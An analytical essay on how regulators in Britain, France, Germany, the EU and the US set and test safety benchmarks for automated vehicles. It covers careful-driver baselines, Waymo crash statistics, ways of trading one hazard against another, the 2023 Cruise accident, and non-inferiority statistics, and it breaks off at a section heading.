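The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft. Under the Act, the principles must aim for authorised vehicles to have a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human ...", and for road safety in Great Britain to be better than it would otherwise be. The draft uses the "equivalent" standard for authorised vehicles.

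The baseline for the first outcome is a careful driver, and the baseline for the second is British roads without automated cars. A car exactly as safe as a careful driver improves road safety if it replaces a cross-section of drivers, but not if it replaces only careful ones.

The Act is law, but the statement is not yet in effect. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, gave 9 September 2026 as the consultation's closing date and expects the statement to go before Parliament in 2027. In October the technology trade association techUK wrote in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the department would now analyse the responses.

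The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everybody who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which driver to use as the standard. When the previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56 per cent of respondents were in favour and 39 per cent against. Some critics wanted a more ambitious standard, and others doubted that the cars could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

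The phrase "careful and competent" comes from the law on human driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* calls it the existing legal benchmark for human drivers. A court can apply it to a single manoeuvre, by asking whether the driver should have slowed down at a particular corner, without knowing how often careful drivers crash. In its consultation, the department considers careful and competent driving a higher standard than average driving, but does not say how much higher.

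Authorities can also disagree about who counts as a careful and competent driver. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a definition for automated lane keeping under which such a driver is good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a standard most licensed drivers would presumably not meet.

Under the tenth British principle, any human data used for comparison should come from comparable places and represent drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This is difficult with crash records. The police may note that a driver who crashed was drunk or speeding, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles such people drive without crashing. Suppose drivers break some rule on 40 per cent of miles. An analyst who drops the rule-breakers' crashes but keeps their miles will set the baseline 40 per cent too low, and a car as safe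 as a law-abiding driver will appear to fail.

### French targets from police records

STRMTG's technical guide of November 2025 states that quantitative targets for collisions must use competent, prudent driving as the reference, in line with the EU regulation. STRMTG considers this requirement even stronger for a transport service, because the driver would be a professional.

The calculation begins with police records of injury crashes between 2015 and 2019, divided by the distance driven. STRMTG then makes three corrections:

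1. It multiplies the non-fatal crashes by a factor for those missing from the police file, which it estimates by comparison with a register in the Rhône department.
2. It multiplies all the rates by 0.2, to represent a competent, prudent driver and the EU's medium-term goal of fewer road crashes.
3. It lets designers and service organisers add a safety margin.

This table applies the first two corrections. All the rates are crashes per billion kilometres.

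| | Fatal, recorded | Fatal, target | Non-fatal, recorded | Under-reporting factor | Non-fatal, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways and similar roads | 1.9 | 0.4 | 39 | 2.9 | 23 |
| National roads | 7.9 | 1.6 | 92 | 3.4 | 62 |
| Other roads | 6.3 | 1.3 | 107 | 3.4 | 73 |
| Urban public transport | 28.4 | 5.7 | 577 | 1 | 115 |

A factor of 0.2 means an 80 per cent cut for fatal crashes. For non-fatal crashes on other roads, the target is only 32 per cent below the police figure, because the first correction raises the baseline before the second lowers it. This is fair if the operator of the automated vehicles counts every injury, including those not reported to the police.

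STRMTG does not specify how much of the 0.2 factor reflects the careful driver and how much reflects the road-safety goal. If the goal accounted for a halving of crashes, the careful driver's crash rate would be 40 per cent of the average driver's. If it accounted for a smaller reduction, the careful driver's rate would have to be lower still. STRMTG includes no separate factor for professional drivers. It applies the same 0.2 to public transport figures, which already come largely from professional drivers, as to figures for roads where anyone may drive.

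The choice of row matters too. The public transport target allows an automated shuttle doing a bus's job 4.5 times as many fatal crashes per kilometre as the target for other roads does. City buses are large and operate among pedestrians, so the higher figure does not show that their drivers are bad. STRMTG lets applicants combine the rows to match where the system will operate, or use other recognised and statistically representative data if they can justify it.

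Before dividing the target among the vehicle's electronic functions, the designer subtracts the crashes that have other causes. These include mechanical failures, human and organisational errors, and accidents that even a competent, prudent driver could not reasonably avoid, such as being hit from behind at a red light. Experts make the initial estimate of this share. If they put it at 30 per cent, the target for fatal crashes on other roads falls from about 1.3 to 0.9.

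The EU's suggested 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is hard to compare with these targets because converting it to deaths per kilometre depends on speed. At 40 km/h it equals 2.5 deaths per billion kilometres, about twice the French target for fatal crashes on other roads. At 80 km/h it equals 1.25, almost the same as the French target.

### Waymo's fleet and human drivers

Alphabet's Waymo runs the leading paid robotaxi service in the United States. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes with human benchmarks in 2024, over 7.1 million miles, and again in 2025, over 56.7 million miles. A separate study used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. The last column below is the fleet's rate divided by the human rate.

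| Miles | Outcome | Human baseline | Reduction | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | Human benchmark | 55% | 0.45 |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | Human benchmark | 80% | 0.20 |
| 56.7 million | Serious-injury crashes | Human benchmark | 85% | 0.15 |
| 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | All drivers | 88% | 0.12 |
| 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | Drivers of the newest cars | 86% | 0.14 |
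| 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | All drivers | 92% | 0.08 |
| 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | Drivers of the newest cars | 90% | 0.10 |

These ratios are central estimates, and they are less certain for rare outcomes such as serious injuries. The British consultation quotes the 85 per cent figure and also gives reductions of 92 per cent in crashes that injure pedestrians and 82 per cent both in crashes that injure cyclists and in those that injure motorcyclists.

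We can also use the ratios to compare the fleet with stricter baselines. A ratio of 0.15 for serious-injury crashes means that a careful driver would need a rate 85 per cent below the benchmark to match the fleet. If we took the French factor of 0.2 as a rough guess at a very good driver's crash rate relative to the benchmark, the fleet would do better than that driver on serious injuries, the same on injuries of any kind in the earlier data, and worse on police-reported crashes. STRMTG did not design the factor for American roads, so this comparison only shows how much the result can depend on which outcome is measured.

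According to the Department for Transport, Waymo itself conducted the research on 56.7 million miles and supplied its data for the insurance study. The department calls both peer-reviewed or based on peer-reviewed methods, but warns that the findings concern one operator and may not hold for other companies or for Britain. The 56.7 million miles end in January 2025, while Waymo reported 170.7 million miles by the end of that year and 200 million in February 2026. If Waymo has changed its software since January 2025, the results describe an earlier system.

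*Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides a partial check that does not rely on mileage, comparing the mix of crash types in automated and human driving. It uses the reports that all companies file under a US federal order. The mix is consistent with the earlier finding by Kusano and colleagues that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. But it cannot show that a fleet is safer overall, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash became twice as frequent.

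### What the adjustments change

Kusano and colleagues corrected their first comparison for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. Such corrections can reverse a result, as the French figures illustrate.

Unreported crashes can change the result of the comparison. Suppose an automated fleet drives on France's "other roads", reports every injury crash and has 200 per billion kilometres. That is 87 per cent more than the police figure of 107 for human drivers, but 45 per cent fewer than the human figure of 364 after correction for under-reporting.

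Road type matters because motorways have fewer crashes per kilometre than other roads. Suppose a fleet never uses motorways and has 107 recorded non-fatal crashes per billion kilometres, the same rate as human drivers on the roads it uses. If an analyst compares it with a population that drives half its distance on motorways and has a rate of 73, the fleet will look 47 per cent worse than humans.

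Location is harder to correct for. The insurance study calibrated its human benchmark by zip code, so that a fleet in San Francisco would not be compared with drivers in a quiet suburb. The Department for Transport doubts that British records are good enough for similar local comparisons, because some police forces have had problems collecting data.

In the insurance study, Waymo's reduction in property-damage claims is 88 per cent compared with all drivers and 86 per cent compared with drivers of the newest cars. These rounded figures imply that drivers of the newest cars have roughly 14 per cent fewer such claims than drivers in general. The choice between these baselines hardly matters for Waymo, but a fleet with only 10 per cent fewer claims than the average driver would have about 5 per cent more than drivers of the newest cars.

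Even careful adjustment cannot fix a comparison between rates that count different things. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, compared with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the United States, an apparent 20 per cent improvement. The paper advises caution. The automated figure includes near-misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police, and it divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. Both problems make automated cars look worse than they are. An incident database may also miss many ordinary crashes, which would make the cars look better, so they could be either safer or less safe than human drivers.

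### Crash rates and driving behaviour

Most of these comparisons so far have used a statistical benchmark, the crash rate of a population. A behavioural benchmark is instead what a competent driver would have done in a given situation. The British draft relies on behavioural benchmarks, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather, and techUK supports that choice. The US federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, also plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests for them, Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*.

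Behavioural tests have a practical advantage. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to be certain whether a vehicle meets the requirements. The Department for Transport rejected a numerical target partly because it would need large amounts of data, and partly because crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car.

The department considers that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers, and road safety will improve. This is plausible, but it does not follow, because a crash rate depends on how often a car gets into each dangerous situation as well as on how it behaves there. For example, if an automated car leaves large gaps in front of it, other drivers may keep moving into them, which could put the car in dangerous situations more often.

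| Invented figures | Careful human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden cut-ins per million miles | 10 | 30 |
| Share that end in a crash | 20% | 10% |
| Resulting crashes per million miles | 2 | 3 |

An examiner who watched the car respond to cut-ins would rate it better than the human drivers, and the fleet would still have 50 per cent more cut-in crashes. A good examiner might notice that the gaps the car leaves encourage other drivers to cut in. But no single response would reveal the problem, because each one is competent.

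A fleet can also have a low crash rate while behaving in ways no competent driver would. Stillman reports that Waymo recalled thousands of its cars and suspended its freeway service after cars drove at speed through construction zones. Stillman also reports that the cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Passing a stopped school bus usually injures nobody, so this failure barely affects an injury rate over millions of miles. Competent drivers stop anyway because a child may run out, so the statistical results can be correct without excusing the failure.

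Regulators therefore have reason to use both benchmarks. STRMTG warns that its numerical targets are averages, and that a designer who meets them must still deal with any particularly dangerous spot on the route. The designer may have to change the road layout there, or keep the vehicles off the road in very bad weather.

Britain uses the benchmarks at different times: the government will authorise vehicles mainly on their behaviour, then publish an annual report on whether the fleet achieves the two outcomes in the Act. A car could pass the behavioural test and still crash more often than careful drivers do. It might take years to find out, because the department does not expect early deployments to produce enough data in the short to medium term for statistically significant conclusions about a numerical standard.

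## Trading one hazard against another

Suppose traffic in a city kills ten people a year, six in cars and four on foot. Automated cars then replace the human drivers, and the annual toll becomes two people in cars and six on foot. People travel by car and on foot as much as before.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 6 | 2 | −67% |
| Pedestrians | 4 | 6 | +50% |
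| Total | 10 | 8 | −20% |

Whether these cars are at least as safe as human drivers depends on whether the occupants' gain can make up for the pedestrians' loss. Under a net criterion it can, because only the weighted sum of all harms must not rise. Under a component-wise criterion it cannot, because no single hazard, or no single group's risk, may rise. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the harms and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, the two criteria are:

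- net: w₁h₁(S) + w₂h₂(S) + … ≤ w₁h₁(B) + w₂h₂(B) + …
- component-wise: hᵢ(S) ≤ hᵢ(B) for every i

The component-wise criterion is stricter. A system meets it if and only if it meets the net criterion under every choice of positive weights. The automated cars meet the net criterion if all deaths count equally, but fail it once a pedestrian's death counts more than twice as much as an occupant's.

A component-wise test needs no weights, but someone still has to choose the components. If all pedestrians are one component, a car that kills fewer pedestrians overall passes, even if it kills slightly more children. If children are a separate component, the same car fails. If every street corner were a separate component, probably no new system would ever pass. If all deaths are a single component, the test is the same as a net test with equal weights.

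### What French applicants may offset

The French GAME decree refers to the "overall" level of safety, which seems to let a reduction in one hazard offset an increase in another. But STRMTG's 2022 guide for metros and tramways limits what applicants may add together.

Applicants cannot count the safety gained when passengers switch from a more dangerous mode of transport because, according to STRMTG, this would inevitably reduce the safety of future systems. Suppose existing trams cause one death per billion passenger-kilometres and cars cause five. If a new tramway draws half its passengers from cars and half from older trams, their average death rate without it would be three per billion passenger-kilometres. If the applicant could count the switch, the new tramway could be three times as dangerous as existing ones and still pass.

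The exclusion can also block a useful project. A tramway twice as dangerous as the older ones would still save lives if the only alternative were not to build it. STRMTG's rule makes sense because it is usually possible to build a tramway as safe as those already running.

The second limit is that applicants cannot use gains on "individual" accidents, such as a tram hitting a pedestrian or dragging someone along, to make up for a weakness on "collective" accidents, such as derailments, collisions and fires. STRMTG's reasons are that collective accidents are more severe and may attract more media attention, which it links to public aversion.

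This limit applies in only one direction. Suppose a new tramway cuts deaths in derailments and collisions from six to two over its lifetime, while pedestrian deaths rise from four to six. The wording does not rule out that exchange, although the applicant would have to justify it. If deaths in derailments and collisions instead rose from four to six while pedestrian deaths fell from six to two, the applicant could not offset the increase, even though total deaths would fall from ten to eight in both cases.

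Applicants may still compensate for a structural weakness with another measure, such as a lower speed limit on a tight curve. This need not increase any hazard, because the slower tram may be no more likely to derail than a faster one on a gentler curve. If an applicant cannot justify the overall approach or the measures against the identified risks, the guide requires something closer to a component-wise test. The applicant must then take compensating measures and show that the system is safe for each potential accident.

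In its 2025 guide for automated road transport, STRMTG still excludes modal shift and still allows measures to compensate for one another. The passage on the overall level of safety no longer mentions collective accidents. Applicants must still demonstrate safety for each feared event separately, but if they cannot do enough about some events, they may make trade-offs across a set of them, considering whether society would accept the kinds of event involved.

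A flat prohibition has therefore become a matter of judgement. An applicant could argue that a small increase in the risk of fire is acceptable because the shuttles will hit far fewer cyclists, and an assessor could answer that the public would never accept passengers burning in a driverless vehicle. Neither could settle the disagreement by quoting the guide. STRMTG does not explain the change. One possible reason is that a single accident could kill fewer people in a small shuttle than in a metro, but the guide also covers larger vehicles.

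Numerical targets can also restrict trade-offs. STRMTG wants a separate target for each level of severity, so a shuttle's low death rate cannot compensate for a high injury rate.

### Rule 9 and the licensing decision

The German ethics commission's rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents, in which a car can no longer stop in time and its software influences who gets hurt. The rule forbids distinguishing between people by age, sex or other personal features. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The last two provisions seem to conflict, since software that minimises injuries will sometimes injure one person where different software would have injured two others.

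The commission's explanation in the BMVI report depends on whether the people making the decision know who the victims will be. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court ruled on the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that the state must not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. In that case the victims are already on board, whereas a programmer who writes a general rule years before an accident does not know who they will be. The commission therefore thinks that minimising the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to "every single road user in equal measure".

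The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they are, and everyone's overall risk falls. The commission still refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not agree on what the car should do if several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many of them it can save.

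The wording of rule 9 does not cover licensing. But the reasoning about programming also applies to the licence, because it too is granted before the accidents, when nobody knows who the victims will be. By that reasoning, the licence would be justified if it reduced everyone's risk, and whether it does depends on how people travel.

Suppose the city in the first example has a million inhabitants. Either they all ride and walk in the same proportions, or half of them only ride and the other half only walk.

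| Annual risk of death, per million people | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if all ride and walk alike | 10 | 8 |
| People who only ride | 12 | 4 |
| People who only walk | 8 | 12 |

If everyone travels in the same way, each person's risk falls by 20 per cent even though pedestrian deaths rise by half, so the comparison with vaccination holds. But if some people only walk, their risk rises and they get no benefit in return, as if they had a vaccine's side effects without the immunity. The commission's condition is then not met, and licensing the cars would need another justification.

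The vaccination example fits better if "in equal measure" means only that nobody's risk may rise. Taken literally, the phrase would rule out even a car that cut riders' risk by 60 per cent and pedestrians' risk by only 10 per cent. The commission can hardly have wanted to refuse a licence on that ground, since its rule 2 requires only a positive balance of risks.

The last sentence of Rule 9 forbids those who take part in generating mobility risks from sacrificing those who do not. Someone standing on the pavement seems uninvolved, but a pedestrian crossing the road is a harder case, and the commission does not define who counts as uninvolved. If the sentence applied to licensing, it would give pedestrians more protection than a net criterion does.

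### Protecting each category of road user

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) applies both criteria together. Fourteen independent experts wrote it as advice to the European Commission, so its recommendations are not law. The first recommendation is that automated vehicles should reduce, or at least not increase, physical harm to their users and the road users around them, compared with a benchmark based on conventional driving. It adds that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or vehicle passengers, may end up at greater risk than under the same benchmark.

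The cars in the first example meet the first requirement but fail the second. They would fail it even if they also relieved congestion and cut pollution, because the experts do not accept other benefits as compensation for physical harm.

The recommendation also applies to each new model or software update. Bonnefon and colleagues say that an average reduction across a developer's vehicles, or across all automated vehicles, is not enough. A company could not offset a dangerous van with a safe saloon. This stricter test needs more data, since each category of road user suffers only some of the injuries and each update covers only some of the distance driven. The experts warn that conclusive statistics on injuries and deaths may take decades.

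A component-wise test also accepts the existing distribution of risk. If cyclists account for 5 per cent of the time people spend on the road and 15 per cent of the deaths, an automated car can pass without lowering their risk. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest in their fifth recommendation that automated vehicles could instead reduce such inequalities, for example by slowing down for cyclists or leaving them more room.

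Giving cyclists more room may leave less for others, which the experts accept only if the total harm to other road users does not rise. They also require evidence that the cars can reliably recognise the group they are supposed to protect. The car then shifts some of its safety gains to cyclists without making anyone else worse off than before. In unavoidable crashes, the experts would likewise prefer to let the car's behaviour follow from how it distributes risk in ordinary driving, instead of programming it to choose between particular victims.

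The choice of categories can still hide increased risk to some people. Bonnefon and colleagues mention young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired sight as pedestrians who may need extra protection, but their first recommendation does not list these groups as separate categories. A car that protected most pedestrians better and wheelchair users worse could satisfy that recommendation as long as the average for pedestrians improved.

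### How the weights decide the result

Under a net criterion, the weights given to different harms can matter as much as the accident figures. In the next example, automated cars cause fewer deaths but more serious injuries.

| Invented figures, per year | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 8 |
| Serious injuries | 100 | 130 |
| Total, if an injury counts as 0.1 deaths | 20 | 21 |
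| Total, if an injury counts as 0.05 deaths | 15 | 14.5 |

The cars prevent two deaths and cause 30 additional serious injuries, so they fail if ten serious injuries count as one death and pass if twenty do, with the result changing at fifteen. We cannot learn the right weight from accident research, because it depends on how bad we think losing a leg is compared with dying.

EU railway law uses the first of these weights. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5 June 2009* counts one serious injury as 0.1 deaths, the same ratio that the Swiss signalling engineers use. The resulting unit, "fatalities and weighted serious injuries", gives no weight to minor injuries. The EU uses it to check whether railway safety is getting worse in any member state.

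The check is partly net and partly component-wise. It uses separate reference values for passengers, employees, level crossing users, unauthorised people on the tracks, and other third parties, plus a sixth for society as a whole, meaning all of these groups combined. Within each category, fewer deaths can offset more injuries, but a country cannot offset greater risk to employees with lower risk to passengers.

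The components allow some leeway. A country whose latest year is worse than the reference value still passes if a weighted average of recent years is at most 20 per cent above that value. If the average is higher, the EU's railway agency checks whether the worst single accident in the recent data was more severe than any in the data behind the reference value. If it was, the agency leaves it out and recalculates the average.

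The EU method may leave an unusually severe accident out of the calculation. There is a statistical reason for this, because one rare disaster can dominate a small country's figures for years without indicating that its railways have deteriorated. In France, STRMTG takes nearly the opposite approach to collective accidents, treating their severity as a reason not to offset them at all.

A country that still fails goes through two more checks, one of which looks for a statistically significant rise in the number of accidents. If the result is "probable deterioration", the worst possible, the country has to explain the likely causes and, if appropriate, submit a plan to improve safety, but the result does not require it to stop any trains. ERA still publishes these assessments, and the page for its *Report Assessment of achievement of safety targets* (2026) lists outdated reference values as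 a known weakness of the method. If railways have become safer since the EU set those values, a country can lose some of the improvement without failing.

### Whether to add harms up

The simplest argument for a net criterion is that a city that rejects the automated cars has ten deaths a year instead of eight. Each of the four occupants the cars would have saved matters as much as each of the two pedestrians they would have killed. A component-wise rule gives pedestrians a veto over a change that saves more people than it kills, only because the current distribution of danger favors them.

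Opponents of aggregation reply that no single person experiences the total. A pedestrian who never gets into a car gains nothing from its occupants' safety, and she can complain that they were made safer by putting her at greater risk. If she rode as much as everyone else, she would share in the gain as well as the loss and would have no such complaint. One can answer that her gains from other policies make up for this loss, but that works only if the losses do not keep falling on the same people.

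But a method that rejects aggregation can still favour the cars. Some contractualist philosophers compare individual complaints instead of adding them up. If the city licenses the cars, the annual risk to each person who only walks rises by 4 in a million. If it refuses, the annual risk to each person who only rides stays 8 in a million higher than it would be with the cars. The rider has the stronger complaint, so this method also favours licensing.

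Comparing individual complaints can also count against the cars. Suppose they lower the annual risk of death by 1 in a million for 900,000 people and raise it by 4 in a million for 100,000 others. The cars then prevent an average of 0.9 deaths a year and cause 0.4, so they pass a net test, but each person put at greater risk has a complaint four times as strong as that of anyone who would lose the benefit if the cars were kept off the road.

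Philosophers also disagree about whether to compare the complaints before or after the accidents happen. Afterwards, a pedestrian killed by an automated car has lost her whole life, not 4 millionths of it, and so has an occupant who died because the city refused the cars. Comparing the complaints at that point makes them more serious on both sides, but does not clearly favor either.

Giving pedestrians a veto requires a further premise, such as that nobody may expose people to more danger for the benefit of others without their consent. This premise has some appeal here, because pedestrians, unlike the car's occupants, do not choose their exposure to it. But it forbids too much. Every new bus route or additional delivery van puts somebody at slightly greater risk without their consent, and authorities also license human drivers, who already kill four pedestrians a year in the example.

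Under a weaker version of the premise, such risks are acceptable as part of a fair exchange, in which people tolerate risks from others because they benefit from the same freedom. A non-driver benefits somewhat from other people's vehicles, for instance when she needs an ambulance, but much less than a motorist does. Ordinary traffic is therefore acceptable, but she still has a reason to object when automated cars shift more of the danger onto her.

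The conflict is sharpest if the city must accept or reject the cars as they are. Suppose instead that engineers make the cars slow down near pedestrians. Pedestrian deaths return to four, while additional rear-end collisions raise occupant deaths from two to three. The total is now seven, and neither group is worse off than with human drivers. Under a net criterion, the first design would have passed, and nobody would have had a reason to look for the second.

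This suggests using the component-wise criterion as a warning. If the risk to any group rises, the manufacturer first has to look for a design that avoids the increase. If none exists, the regulator has to decide whether the overall gain justifies the increase. The regulator may reasonably accept a small increase in risk for a large gain, particularly if the people who bear the increase share in the gain.

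### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about six metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because it clears the lane, but a human driver who had just hit somebody would probably have got out to look before moving the car. Some human drivers have dragged people too, especially when fleeing, so the hazard was not completely new, but the automated car caused it in a new way.

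One accident is not enough to determine whether Cruise's fleet injured fewer people than human drivers would have. Suppose that it did and that the figures were as follows.

| Pedestrians seriously injured per billion miles (invented) | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Struck but not dragged | 99 | 57 |
| Dragged | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

The cars pass a net test. They also pass a component-wise test by category of road user, provided that no category, such as cyclists or passengers, fares worse. Bonnefon and colleagues' recommendation would therefore allow them. The cars fail a component-wise test by hazard, however, because dragging has become three times as common.

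Here the hazard-by-hazard test gives the most useful answer, because the other improvements did not depend on the behavior that caused the dragging. A robotaxi can stay where it is after hitting a person and remain just as good at avoiding collisions. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to change how the software responds after a crash. The argument for offsetting is much stronger when the benefit brings a new hazard that nobody knows how to remove.

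California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident. It considered the vehicles unsafe for public operation and also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Because of that accusation, the suspension does not show whether the department would have tolerated the new hazard in a fleet that was safer overall.

The German commission's comparison with airbags suggests how to treat a company in this position. According to the BMVI report, a death from an airbag that inflates improperly remains a wrong, however many lives airbags save. But the manufacturer is not liable if it has done everything reasonably expected of it to minimise the risk. A robotaxi company could use that defence for a hazard it could neither foresee nor remove, but not for one it knew about and could have fixed with a software update.

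## What evidence shows that a system is at least as safe

Any comparison of harms depends on injury rates that nobody knows exactly. Suppose a town runs a fleet of automated shuttles and a fleet of buses, and each fleet travels five million kilometres. The shuttles seriously injure four people and the buses two. A statistician finds no significant difference, and the shuttle manufacturer announces that the shuttles are as safe as the buses.

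The p-value is 0.69, meaning that if the shuttles and buses were equally dangerous, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 69 per cent of the time. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the shuttles' injury rate runs from 0.3 to 22 times the buses' rate, so the trial was too small to show whether the shuttles were much safer or much more dangerous than the buses.

*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, but never for it. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) criticises projects that counted a replication as successful when both the original study and its repetition found nothing significant. Researchers can almost always get that result by using small enough samples. Similarly, a manufacturer who needs to show only "no significant difference"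 has a reason to stop the trial early, while the sample is still small.

A very large trial can detect differences too small to matter. Two vehicles almost never have exactly the same risk, so with enough kilometres the trial would show a statistically significant difference even if the shuttle were only 0.1 per cent more dangerous. The town needs to know whether the shuttles could be worse by an amount that matters.

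### The non-inferiority test

Medical researchers answer that question with a non-inferiority test. If r(S) and r(B) are the true injury rates of the new system and the baseline, and m is the margin, the two hypotheses are:

- null hypothesis: r(S) − r(B) ≥ m, so the new system is worse by at least the margin
- alternative: r(S) − r(B) < m, so it is either better or worse by less than the margin.

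In this test, the researcher presumes that the new system is too dangerous until the data rule this out. The researcher calculates a confidence interval for the difference, and the system passes only if the upper end is below m. With the usual two-sided 95 per cent interval, a system that is worse by exactly m has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. The margin can also be a ratio. If the town accepts a 10 per cent higher injury rate, the upper end of the interval for the ratio must be below 1.1. The shuttles fail because their upper end is 22.

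The interval also includes 0.3, so that result does not show that the shuttles are worse either, and the comparison is undecided.

A system can also pass and still be measurably worse. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, includes such a case. If a large trial put the shuttles' injury rate between 1.02 and 1.08 times that of the buses, the shuttles would pass with a 10 per cent margin, even though the same data show that they are more dangerous.

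Careless data collection makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Suppose shuttles cause three injuries per million kilometres and buses two, a ratio of 1.5. If the operator also records ten unrelated injuries per million kilometres on each, such as those from passengers fainting, the ratio falls to 13/12, or 1.08. This sort of noise would make it harder to succeed in a test for a difference, but in a non-inferiority test it can hide a higher injury rate.

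### Who should choose the margin

The FDA's guidance covers whether drugs work but expressly excludes their safety. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft open for comments until May 2026, covers both. Under this draft, the margin for safety should be based on a clinical judgement, such as how large an increase in risk is acceptable. Researchers must fix the margin before the trial, because they can hardly prove afterwards that the results did not influence it. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out an important difference, they should admit this instead of choosing whatever margin they can achieve.

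In one of the FDA's examples, streptokinase, an older heart-attack drug, lowered the death rate by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1. The FDA decided that a new drug, reteplase, had to preserve at least half of that 2.1-point benefit. With this margin, the manufacturer had to rule out an increase in the death rate of more than 1.05 percentage points compared with streptokinase, or about ten additional deaths per 1,000 patients. A trial did so, and the FDA approved the drug.

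Setting a margin for automated cars requires the same kind of judgement. Road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013. If automated cars took over all that traffic and their death rate was 10 per cent higher, the most a 10 per cent margin would allow, about 3,300 more people would die each year. A public authority should choose the margin after hearing from the people who would bear the risk. The manufacturer has an interest in a wide margin because it makes the trial cheaper.

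Under the European draft, researchers also can't justify a wider margin by citing other advantages they expect the new treatment to have. They have to demonstrate those advantages first, and the regulator can then weigh them against any loss. A regulator could similarly ask a carmaker to prove that its cars save pedestrians before citing that benefit to excuse more injuries to passengers.

### Miles without a death

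The smallest amount of evidence that can support a claim about deaths comes from a record without any. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). For 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, n must be large enough that a car with rate r would get through without a death only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

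*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies an equivalent formula to American roads. To show that they are at least as safe as the 2013 baseline of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The requirement is smaller for less serious outcomes, at 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

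These figures are lower bounds. A single death during the test raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the first 275 million miles without a death. To have an 80 per cent chance, it would have to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers.

### Proving a modest improvement

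Kalra and Paddock also calculate how many miles it takes to show that a car is better than human drivers when some deaths do occur. If the car's true death rate is 20 per cent below the human one, 5 billion miles give an even chance of demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence. An 80 per cent chance takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100 cars. Their formula, with a margin added, is:

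n = r(S) × (2.49 / (r(B) + m − r(S)))²

The number 2.49 combines the 95 per cent confidence with the 80 per cent chance of success. The formula squares the difference between the car's true rate and the limit it has to beat, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the miles needed.

| True death rate of the car | Miles needed with no margin | Miles needed with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% below human drivers | 11 billion | 5 billion |
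| 5% below | 215 billion | 24 billion |
| Equal | No amount is enough | 57 billion |

Kalra and Paddock give the first two figures in the middle column, and the last column applies the same formula with the margin. They mention non-inferiority as a way to reduce the mileage if society would tolerate slightly worse cars. The reduction is large, but 5 billion miles is still far beyond any test programme. For comparison, Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year.

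Comparing injuries is more practical than comparing deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20 per cent improvement in reported injuries would take 161 million miles. Waymo's 200 million miles by February 2026 exceed that figure but fall short of the 275 million for deaths. A company can therefore have convincing evidence about injuries but very little about deaths.

### When the baseline is uncertain

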